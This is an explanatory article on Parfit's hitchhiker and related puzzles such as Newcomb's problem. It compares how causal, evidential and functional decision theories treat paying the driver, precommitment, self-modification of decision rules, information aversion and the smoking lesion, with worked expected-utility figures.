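# Parfit's hitchhiker, rival decision theories, and critiques of idealised rational choice

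## Parfit's hitchhiker and the theories it tests

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and values. A traveller stuck in a desert gets a lift to town only if a driver foresees that she will pay him once they arrive. By then she is safe, and paying does nothing for her. If she always does what is best for herself at the time, she will refuse to pay in town. The driver foresees this and leaves without her. Philosophers use the case to compare general theories of rational choice, because she refuses under the two best-known theories and pays under several newer ones.

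### The original case

The British philosopher Derek Parfit described the case in the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Despite the case's name, his traveller is driving her own car through the desert at midnight when it breaks down. She stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers him a great reward for a lift home. She can pay only when they get there, so she promises to do so. She is "transparent", which means that a blush or her tone of voice gives away every lie. She is also "never self-denying", which means that she may act on all sorts of desires, including love for her family, but never does what she believes will be worse for herself. Handing over the reward once she is home would be worse for her, so she knows that she will not keep her promise. Since she cannot hide this, the stranger knows it too, and he leaves her there.

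Parfit argues that she cannot simply decide, there and then, to keep her promise while remaining never self-denying, even though that decision would get her home. She knows that paying will be worse for her and that she never does what will be worse for her. She therefore knows that she will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. To decide to pay, she would have to believe that she will not remain never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that she would believe this only if it were true. She would then have become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for her. Parfit agrees that she would be better off as that person, which was his original point.

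Parfit's target was what he calls the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's supremely rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible. He wanted to show that never acting against her own interests can make someone's life go worse, even if she is never mistaken about those interests. His first example was Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion. If she cared much less, she would find the work boring and be even less happy. This example works only if happiness is what makes Kate's life go well. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one most wants can answer that the overwork serves Kate's strongest desire. Parfit added the desert example for readers who hold that view, because being stranded is bad for the traveller on any ordinary view of what is good for her. He did not conclude that the Self-interest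 Theory is false, since he thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally.

### A dying traveller and a driver who reads faces

Parfit mentions neither thirst nor death, and he gives no numbers. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied much of what people now associate with the case. The wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, by Academian and Heighn, quotes at length a blog post in which he has the traveller running out of water and close to death. His traveller need not be an especially bad liar, as Parfit's is, because the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who is very good at spotting lies. This driver is as selfish as the traveller, so he will take her only if he expects to gain by it. The price is $100 from a cash machine. In a later entry with the same title, Yudkowsky (last updated 2016) raised the price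 to $1,000 and had the traveller value her life at $1,000,000.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy and give him no way to enforce payment afterwards. Parfit had assumed that he was completely transparent to keep his argument simple, though he remarked that real people are transparent only to some degree. An accuracy rate quantifies that degree. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets it at only 70%.

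All these versions are ambiguous because the traveller's face shows what she thinks now, while the driver wants to know what she will do at the cash machine. Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, distinguishes behaviour games, in which the other party predicts what the player will actually do, from disposition games, in which he judges some state she is in at the time, such as an intention. Barnes counts the hitchhiker as a disposition game, so on his reading a traveller might form a sincere intention to pay, lose it on the road, and end up with both her life and her money. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues instead that an agent is transparent, in the sense that makes trouble for her, when others can reliably predict what she will do. Yudkowsky's driver is closer to Greene's reading. He also asks the traveller whether she has really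 thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another in the city, and he watches her face as she answers. The theories differ most clearly if the driver correctly predicts what she will do, and the arithmetic that follows assumes that he does.

### What each policy is worth

Events then run in a fixed order:

1. The driver makes his offer.
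2. He reads the traveller and forms a view on whether she will pay.
3. He takes her to town or leaves her in the desert.
4. If she reaches town, she chooses whether to pay, and he can do nothing about it if she refuses.

Comparing her prospects requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how much she values it. Here, being left in the desert counts as 0, rescue followed by payment as 999,000, and rescue without payment as 1,000,000. These numbers reflect everything she cares about, not only money, so they would have to be different if cheating the driver would weigh on her conscience. The choice of which outcome counts as 0 doesn't affect the comparison. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* puts abandonment at −1,000,000, which lowers every figure by a million and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

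The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Parfit uses the term "expected benefit" and gives the example of an act with a nine-in-ten chance of bringing some benefit B and a one-in-ten chance of a loss twice as large. Its expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B.

The traveller can apply this to a policy, a rule saying what she does in each situation she might observe. Only one situation matters here, so she has two policies to compare. Suppose that the driver is right 99% of the time about travellers of both kinds. (This goes a little beyond a skill at detecting lies, since it means that he also wrongly turns away one honest traveller in a hundred.)

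| Policy | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if I reach town | 999,000 | 0 | 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 |
| Refuse if I reach town | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |

Paying is the better policy by 979,010, and the driver doesn't have to be a very accurate predictor for it to remain better. At 70% accuracy, paying is worth 699,300 and not paying is worth 300,000. With these utilities, paying stays ahead as long as the driver is right slightly more than 50.02% of the time. The threshold changes with the payoffs, as Barnes points out for games of this type generally.

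The comparison changes once the traveller is in town. An act is what an agent does at one moment, and at the cash machine she can either pay and end with 999,000 or refuse and end with 1,000,000. The driver's accuracy no longer matters, because he has already predicted her choice and driven her to town. Refusing is better by 1,000 for every traveller who gets this far.

Both calculations are correct. Of a hundred travellers who would pay, about ninety-nine reach town, and each gives up 1,000 there. Of a hundred who would refuse, about one reaches town, and she does better than any of the payers. Those who think the traveller should pay must explain why a calculation that includes the chance of being left in the desert should still guide her once she is safe in town. Those who think she should refuse must explain why good reasoning leaves ninety-nine out of a hundred such travellers to die,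 when a policy open to any of them would have saved nearly all.

Besides single acts and policies, there is the agent's disposition, a settled tendency to act in a certain way that others may be able to detect. Barnes defines a disposition to do something as a property of the agent that tends to cause her to do it, and he distinguishes it from a prediction that she will. Someone may have a real tendency to keep promises but a stronger one to keep her money, and an observer who knew both would expect her not to pay. A precommitment, by contrast, is a step taken in advance that makes a later act unavoidable or attaches a penalty to not doing it, such as signing a contract that a court would enforce. If the traveller could sign such a contract, the puzzle would disappear, because the driver would not need to study her face and there would be no question about what she should do in town.

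### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Parfit's hitchhiker resembles Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

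People who take both boxes usually reason that the money is either there or not, and that box A adds $1,000 in both cases. People who take one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave rich. A different theory of choice supports each decision.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. In symbols, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

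Σ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, *x* is everything she has observed, and P(*o* | *x*, *a*) is the probability of the outcome given her observations and the fact that she performs the act.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A simple way of writing it changes one term:

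Σ P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

Here do(*a*) means that she supposes her act is different, lets its effects change accordingly, and holds everything else fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why the change matters with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learned that she had taken the $1 might suspect she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. The conditional probability reflects this inference. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, with the rest of the world unchanged, she would be $99 poorer.

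The two formulas lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. If we treat dollars as utilities, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 to an agent who follows EDT, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes only box B. An agent who follows CDT assigns some probability *q* to box B being full. Her choice cannot change what the predictor has done, so *q* is the same for both options. Taking only box B is worth *q* × 1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, so she takes both.

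The two theories agree about the hitchhiker, however, because the traveller's observations *x* now include the fact that she is in town. Given that fact, her chance of having been rescued is 1 whether she pays or refuses, so both formulas give 999,000 for paying and 1,000,000 for refusing. Greene attributes this agreement to an assumption both theories share, that a rational agent picks whatever is best at the time of decision.

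Parfit's hitchhiker more closely resembles a variant of Newcomb's problem, credited by Yudkowsky and Soares to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million before she chooses. They call leaving the $1,000 in this variant precisely equivalent to paying the driver. That is slightly too strong, since an agent who sees an empty box B can still collect $1,000 from box A, whereas the stranded traveller has nothing left to choose. But both cases tempt the agent in the same way, because she already has the large prize in view and must give up a small one to be the kind of agent who receives it. Yudkowsky finds the hitchhiker case more natural, since the driver has an ordinary motive, unlike the strange being who fills the boxes.

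There are broadly two ways to argue that paying is rational. Some philosophers hold that the traveller should carry out a plan that was rational to adopt in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is carried out or predicted, including in the driver's assessment of her.

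Many people would pay because they keep their word. Yudkowsky concedes this in a footnote, but he wants to know whether the traveller would survive if she were perfectly selfish and had only correct principles of choice to guide her. The problem also arises for an unselfish traveller. If she wants every spare dollar to go to famine relief, she has the same reason to refuse to pay once she is in town, and the same prospect of dying in the desert if the driver can tell that she would refuse. Greene takes a theory of rationality to begin once an agent's goals are fixed, whether she wants personal wealth or the happiness of everyone on earth. This raises the question of whether one general rule for choosing would serve both travellers well, whatever they valued.

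## Causal decision theory: refuse in town, bind yourself beforehand

Causal decision theory gives the same advice to the selfish traveller and to the one saving for famine relief. Each should keep her money once she is in town, but in the desert, before the driver has read her face, she should take any available step that would force her to pay later. Defenders of the theory see no conflict, because binding herself in the desert would get the traveller rescued, while paying in town would get her nothing.

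### What would happen if she paid

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from an ordinary way of thinking over a major decision, in which a person asks, for each act she is considering, what would happen if she performed it. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, sums up the resulting theory as the advice to "do your best to improve the world in which you find yourself". EDT's advice is instead to give yourself good news about the world. Causal theorists complain that this can favour an act that makes the world worse than the alternatives would.

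An agent often doesn't know what her acts would lead to. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this in 1981 by having her divide her belief among a set of dependency hypotheses. Each of these, in the definition that *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes from him, is a "maximally specific proposition" about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. For each act *A* she then calculates

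U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × V(*A*, *K*)

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses *K*, P(*K*) is her credence (her degree of belief) in a hypothesis, and V(*A*, *K*) is the value of doing *A* if that hypothesis is true.

P(*K*) is an unconditional credence, so it stays the same whichever act she is evaluating. In Newcomb's problem she considers two hypotheses: that box B is full and that it is empty. Suppose she is 60% confident that it is full. Taking one box is then worth 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000, and taking both is worth 0.6 × 1,001,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 601,000. An evidential theorist would replace the 60% with 99% when evaluating one box and with 1% when evaluating two. Lewis doesn't allow this, because neither act would put money into the box or take it out. Stalnaker (1980) grants that if a two-boxer had taken only one box, it would have been rational to bet on her getting the million.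 But he sees no reason for her to wish she had done so, since she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

In town, the traveller has only one dependency hypothesis left. Paying would leave her with 999,000 and refusing would leave her with 1,000,000. She gives this hypothesis a credence of 1, so those are also the values of U for the two acts, and she refuses. (This assumes that she is sure she is really in town, and not part of a simulation that the driver is running in order to predict her.)

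### The dominance argument

Causal theorists can reach the same conclusion without assigning any probabilities. One act dominates another if it turns out better in every state of the world. Taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it brings an extra $1,000 whether box B is full or empty. The general principle, as stated by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who has discussed this argument on his blog, is that nobody should pick an option when she can name another that she knows would leave her better off. A traveller who pays in town breaks this principle, because she knows that paying leaves her exactly 1,000 worse off.

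*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, supports two-boxing with the example of an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice even if the friend doesn't exist. A one-boxer might answer that she has to act on her own information, not her friend's. The traveller in town can't give this answer, because she already knows everything a friend could tell her about the driver's decision. The causal case for refusing to pay is therefore, if anything, stronger than the case for taking both boxes.

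But dominance reasoning can also go badly wrong. The same chapter describes a student who reasons that she shouldn't study because, whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have more fun if she doesn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. A dominance argument works only if the states are independent of the acts, and EDT and CDT disagree about what independence is. EDT requires that learning which act was chosen does not change the probability of the state. CDT requires causal independence. On Gibbard and Harper's definition, as Kevin Dorst reports it, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one of them exactly when it would hold given the other. The driver's decision is causally independent of the traveller's choice in this sense, since he would have brought her to town whatever she then did at the cash machine.

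Defenders of FDT can reply that every theory therefore has its own notion of dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the driver's prediction and the traveller's choice both depend on the output of her decision procedure, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. If this dependence counts, whether the driver trusts her is no more independent of her choice than passing an exam is of studying, so refusing does not dominate paying. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which argues for FDT, accepts that the best option can be causally dominated and traces CDT's errors to dependency hypotheses that leave too much out.

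This reply shows that the dominance argument needs a further premise to settle the dispute, namely that only causal dependence matters to a choice. But the reply is harder to accept in town than in Newcomb's problem. The student doesn't yet know whether she will pass, and Newcomb's agent doesn't know what is in box B, but the traveller knows that the driver trusted her. To use the reply, she must give weight to a state in which he didn't trust her, which she knows isn't the actual one.

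### What binding is worth

Lewis's formula gives a different answer if the traveller applies it earlier. Suppose that, before the driver looks at her, she can send her bank an irrevocable instruction to pay him if she reaches town. He can't inspect the instruction and still goes by her face, with the same 99% accuracy. Her face now depends causally on whether she sends the instruction. Her two dependency hypotheses are that he will read her correctly (credence 0.99) and that he will misread her (credence 0.01). The sums are the same as for the policies of paying and refusing, so binding herself is worth 989,010 and staying free is worth 10,000.

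Under CDT, she should therefore pay any price below 979,010 for the instruction. If the driver could check with the bank that she had sent it, he would be certain to take her, and the instruction would be worth slightly more, 989,000.

All of this value disappears once he has read her. Suppose he has decided but not yet told her, and let *r* be her credence that he will take her to town.

| When she can bind herself | Value if bound | Value if free | Gain from binding |
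|---|---|---|---|
| Before the driver reads her | 989,010 | 10,000 | 979,010 |
| After he reads her, before she knows his decision | 999,000 × *r* | 1,000,000 × *r* | None (a loss of 1,000 × *r*) |
| In town | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | None (a loss of 1,000) |

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Simon Burgess (2004) with the observation that a CDT agent would eagerly bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes her prediction. They contrast this with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. There, a CDT agent would turn down a device that bound her not to smoke, because it would not improve her chance of survival. Yudkowsky infers that a predictor and a lesion must differ in some way that matters to decisions, even though CDT treats them alike once the prediction has been made. A causal theorist can accept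 this difference and explain it causally, since an early commitment helps cause the prediction but never the lesion. The two cases therefore don't show that decision theory needs a new kind of dependence.

A CDT agent depends heavily on having some way to bind herself beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent doesn't need one, since she can adopt the best disposition on the spot. A traveller who follows CDT and can't bind herself will probably be left behind. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. A causal theorist can similarly say that the stranded traveller never had the chance to exchange 1,000 for her life, because travellers can pay the driver only after he has rescued them.

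### An agent who can rewrite her own rule

The traveller might be able to bind herself without a bank, by changing how she makes decisions. Suppose that at noon she can replace CDT with any other rule, which she will then follow without fail. Under CDT, this change is judged by its effects, like any other act, so she should adopt the rule whose adoption would have the best results.

Suppose two separate journeys depend on this choice. The driver for the first studied her at eleven o'clock, while she still followed CDT, and has made his decision. The driver for the second will study her at one. Both are 99% accurate, so her credence that the first misread her and agreed to take her is 0.01. If she keeps CDT, the first journey is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the second is worth the same. If she adopts the rule "always pay", the value of the second journey rises to 989,010. But the value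 of the first falls to 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990, because she would now pay a driver who had made his decision before she adopted the rule. Her best choice is the rule "pay only drivers who read me after noon", which gives her 10,000 from the first journey and 989,010 from the second.

The margin of 10 is tiny, but it decides the matter for CDT. Strictly speaking, the decision depends on whether the rewriting could have influenced the prediction, not on when the driver made it. If the second driver judged her at one o'clock from a film taken at eleven, her new disposition would not affect his prediction. Under the best rule, she would then not pay him either.

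After the rewriting she no longer follows CDT. She will pay the second driver when she reaches a cash machine, though paying then does nothing for her. Critics conclude that CDT undermines itself, because an agent who follows it will abandon it if she can. They can add that the replacement looks arbitrary, because it treats two equally accurate drivers differently depending on whether they read her before or after noon. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* describes current decision theory, and CDT in particular, as inadequate for any sufficiently intelligent agent that can modify itself.

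The causal theorist replies that acts and dispositions need separate assessments. Adopting a rule at noon and paying at the cash machine are different acts, with different times and effects. Burgess's observation about binding depends on this separation. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a similar thought to James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, who held in 1999 that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. As they summarise his argument, we shouldn't think less of an agent because she lands in a situation that punishes rational predispositions. A contributor to the online discussion *Why one-box?* has the two-boxer agree that rationality is about ending up with the most utility, but distinguish the rational decision from the decision theory it is rational to follow.

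This reply clears CDT of contradiction, since its two pieces of advice concern different acts. But it leaves CDT better suited to be a standard for judging individual acts than a procedure for making decisions, because an agent who follows CDT should adopt a different procedure whenever she can.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit had defended much the same separation for the Self-interest Theory. That theory is concerned only with what is good for the agent, whereas CDT works with any utility function, but both evaluate a change in oneself by its effects. According to Parfit, being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition under the Self-interest Theory, but the theory doesn't require anyone to have it. If someone could acquire a different disposition that would make her life go better, then under the theory it would be irrational not to. A traveller who could have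 made herself trustworthy and did not has therefore failed to follow the theory, so her being stranded is no objection to it. Parfit compares her to a patient who dies because he refused to follow his doctor's good advice to move to a healthier climate.

Parfit uses a story about an armed robbery to argue that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. Handing over the gold would be dangerous, because the family could describe the robber's car to the police and he might kill them all to stop them. Ignoring the threat would also be dangerous, because he might shoot one child to show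 that he means it.

The owner remembers reading Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and drinks a drug he has to hand that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about and asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to run.

Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory of rationality. He also thinks that what the owner does under its influence is irrational, even though it would be irrational for him to cure himself while the robber is still there. He calls this "rational irrationality". So, on a sound theory, it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. People may also be unable to avoid acting irrationally, since the owner would have acted irrationally if he had not taken the drug. On this view,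 a traveller who makes herself trustworthy and later pays has acted irrationally at the cash machine, but she need not regret having become trustworthy.

The robbery is an imperfect model of the hitchhiker. The drug protects the owner by making him impossible to threaten, and nobody wants the crazy things he does, but the driver wants the very act whose rationality is in dispute. Another of Parfit's examples comes closer. Two people share an island, and neither can deceive the other. One has become disposed to carry out every threat he makes, and he has a bomb that could destroy the island, so he forces the other to work for him. The slave frees himself by becoming visibly disposed to ignore threats, which he does by making himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. One day the bomber forgets this and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit says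 that acquiring the belief was rational because the risk was small and freedom was worth a great deal. Refusing the coconut was still irrational, since the slave knew that it would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

He takes this to refute the more general principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. He also argues from promises. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that we should believe that keeping costly promises is rational. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, that implication doesn't support the belief. By the same argument, the fact that a CDT agent would rewrite herself to pay later drivers is no evidence for a theory on which paying is rational.

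Parfit argues only that the Self-interest Theory's advice about beliefs and dispositions gives no grounds for thinking it rational to keep a promise at one's own expense. He allows that there may be other grounds. The island case also differs from the hitchhiker in a way that could matter. The slave refuses after his disposition has failed to protect him, and refusing kills him, whereas the traveller pays a small price after her disposition has saved her life. One can therefore agree with Parfit about the coconut and still think that she should pay, as the philosopher David Gauthier does.

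### Spohn's case for taking one box

Not every causal theorist accepts that CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that the usual analysis fails to separate a decision from the action that follows it. A decision is a state of mind in which beliefs and desires lead to an intention. If the predictor's forecast responds to the decision, then the decision causes both the forecast and the action. Deciding early to take one box therefore leads the predictor to fill box B, so CDT recommends that decision, and the agent later carries it out.

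Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause of the forecast and the choice, which requires no backward causation and does not rely on mere correlation. The philosopher Ellery Eells had already argued that the two must have a common cause, but he left open what it was and placed it before the decision. On Eells's account, an agent who knows her own state of mind when she decides learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, someone who has the desire gains nothing by abstaining. If the desire itself caused cancer, she would have good reason not to have it.

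Spohn raises the objection to his own account that people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide only when they are standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has finished. He answers that a rational person may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this when she deliberates, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his treatment of Newcomb's problem. The objection doesn't apply to Parfit's hitchhiker, because the traveller hears the offer before the driver reads her and can decide then.

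Her difficulty comes later, because she can think again in town. On Spohn's account, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so an agent who expects to decide again about the same act hasn't yet decided. A traveller who follows CDT knows what she would conclude if she reconsidered at the cash machine, so she can make Spohn's early decision only if she can settle the question for good in the desert. That ability would bind her just as the instruction to her bank would, and under standard CDT she should use it. If she lacks it, she faces a second decision in town, and Spohn's argument no longer covers her, because his models of Newcomb's problem contain a single decision and a single act. He says that nobody knows the right general rule for agents who face several decisions in a row. But he accepts maximising expected utility for the last decision, and by that rule she should keep the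 money once she is in town.

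## Evidential decision theory: act on what your choice would tell you

A traveller who follows evidential decision theory also keeps her money in town. Unlike a CDT agent, she treats her act as evidence about the driver's judgement of her, but in town this makes no difference because she already knows what he decided. If she had to choose whether to pay before learning his decision, she would choose to pay.

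### Counting all the evidence

Richard Jeffrey set out EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Arif Ahmed defended it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to EDT, an agent who wants to know how well things will go if she performs an act should consider only the possibilities in which she performs it, and ask how likely each one is. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023) but admit that this reasoning has some appeal. EDT replaces P(*K*) in Lewis's formula for CDT with P(*K* | *A*), because an act can be evidence of things it does not cause.

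Evidentialists see it as an advantage that their theory needs no account of causation. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, conditional probability has an exact definition, while causal influence is hard to define precisely. The textbook adds that, on Jeffrey's theory of utility, the expected utility EDT gives an act equals the act's overall desirability to the agent. EDT therefore never recommends an act when the agent has a more desirable one available, whereas CDT sometimes does.

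EDT is also easier to apply. The student argued that she shouldn't study because she would have more fun if she didn't, whether she passed or failed. Under EDT, she can keep her list of possibilities and correct the probabilities. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. She values passing at 1 without fun and 5 with it, and failing at −8 without fun and −2 with it. Studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

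Under CDT, the student should also study, since studying helps cause passing. EDT and CDT agents can choose differently when two people think alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two partners in crime each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose one of them is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Given that she stays silent, she can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and given that she confesses, 0.8 × 5 = 4 years. An EDT agent therefore stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

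### Why the evidence runs out in town

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see inside box B, so her choice gives her evidence about its contents. The traveller in town already knows that the driver trusted her, so she learns from paying only that she will be 1,000 worse off.

This argument requires her to be almost perfectly certain that she has reached the cash machine. Suppose that a traveller left in the desert has a small chance of hallucinating, in full detail, that she has reached it. If the driver is right 99% of the time, nearly everyone who would pay really gets there, but only one in a hundred of those who would refuse does. Refusing is therefore slight evidence that she is still in the desert, and an EDT agent pays if the chance of such a hallucination is above about one in 99,000. A CDT agent uses the same probability of hallucination for both acts and still refuses. The two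 theories agree about the standard case only because it rules out this kind of doubt.

### A blindfolded traveller

The disagreement is much larger if the traveller does not know what the driver has decided. Suppose he has read her face and decided, but she is blindfolded and too feverish to tell whether she is in his car or still on the sand. She must either authorise her bank to pay him or decline. The payment will go through only if she reaches town, and the driver predicts her choice with 99% accuracy. Under CDT, the probability *r* that he has taken her is the same whichever option she chooses.

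| Theory | Authorise payment | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |
| CDT | 999,000 × *r* | 1,000,000 × *r* |

An EDT agent authorises the payment, and a CDT agent declines.

Now suppose that the EDT agent may take off the blindfold before she decides. She knows that if she looks and sees that she is in town, she will refuse to pay, and that the driver has very probably foreseen this. Looking is therefore worth only 10,000 to her, and she would give up any amount below 979,010 to keep the blindfold on. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000, and EDT recommends paying.

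Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because they think of information as a tool. An agent can ignore information she expects to mislead her, so she should never expect to lose by receiving it. Yet the traveller would pay to avoid learning where she is, even though the information is true and would not mislead her.

Isaacs and Levinstein are less troubled by cases like this. They describe an agent who pays $1 not to see inside the opaque box, because looking would lead her to make a choice she already regards as a mistake. She would rather commit herself to taking one box, but all she can do is avoid looking. Her payment is therefore sensible, given how she will decide later. So an EDT agent, like a CDT agent, can want protection from her own future use of the theory.

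### What Good's theorem assumes

The view that free information never harms a rational agent has a famous argument behind it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an informed decision always has at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the possible answers to a question, and let V(*A*, *E*ⱼ) be the value of act *A* if the answer is *E*ⱼ. An agent who doesn't look must choose one act for all the answers, so the best she can do is

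max over *A* of Σ P(*E*ⱼ) × V(*A*, *E*ⱼ)

An agent who looks first can choose the best act for each answer, which gives her

Σ P(*E*ⱼ) × [max over *A* of V(*A*, *E*ⱼ)]

The second figure can't be lower than the first, because she could always choose the same act whatever she learned.

The comparison works only if P(*E*ⱼ) is the same in both formulas, and for the blindfolded EDT agent it isn't. The probability that the driver took her is 0.99 given that she authorises payment without looking, but 0.01 given that she looks. Looking is evidence about what the driver did, even though it doesn't change what he did, and an EDT agent takes that evidence into account. A CDT agent uses *r* in both formulas, so she has no reason to avoid looking.

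Other assumptions of the theorem hold in this case. One, as Pruss (2026) formulates it, is that the expected utility of a wager, given a piece of information, must not depend on whether anyone has carried out the experiment that reveals it. The traveller meets this condition, since paying in town leaves her with 999,000 whether or not she looked first. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good also assumes the agent is certain she will update by conditionalisation, that is, adopt the probabilities she previously held conditional on what she has now learned. The traveller can be certain of this too, and she wants the blindfold because she knows how she will update and what she will then do.

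Philosophers disagree about how much this damages EDT. Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that it may be false, and that better advice would be to make your act depend on the answer to a question. They think looking first is rational only as a way of doing this. The traveller would refuse to pay no matter what she saw, so by their standard she has no reason to look. Evidentialists can therefore deny that avoiding information is always irrational, but they still have to accept that the traveller will be left behind if nobody gives her a blindfold.

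### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Critics also say that EDT confuses signs with causes. In the 1950s, when the high cancer rate among smokers became widely known, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), someone who believes an explanation like this must decide whether to smoke.

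*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through an example with a gene. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. She is sure smoking doesn't cause cancer, but she thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. EDT values smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Under EDT, she should therefore give up a pleasure she believes is harmless, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer.

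Eells answered with what became known as the tickle defence. If the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, then an agent who notices how much she wants to smoke already has the bad news, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning formally. Let *C* be the presence of the gene, *A* the act of smoking, and *T* a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the gene affects her act only through *T*, then

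P(*A* | *T*, *C*) = P(*A* | *T*, not *C*)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so it follows that

P(*C* | *T*, *A*) = P(*C* | *T*, not *A*)

Once she knows *T*, she learns nothing more about the gene from whether she smokes. Suppose she notices a strong craving and puts her chance of cancer at 80% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth −7 and not smoking is worth −8, so under EDT she smokes.

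David Lewis accepted that this works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who can't tell exactly what they want until they act. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires agents to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He thinks it is fairer to compare the best version of each theory, whether or not people can follow it.

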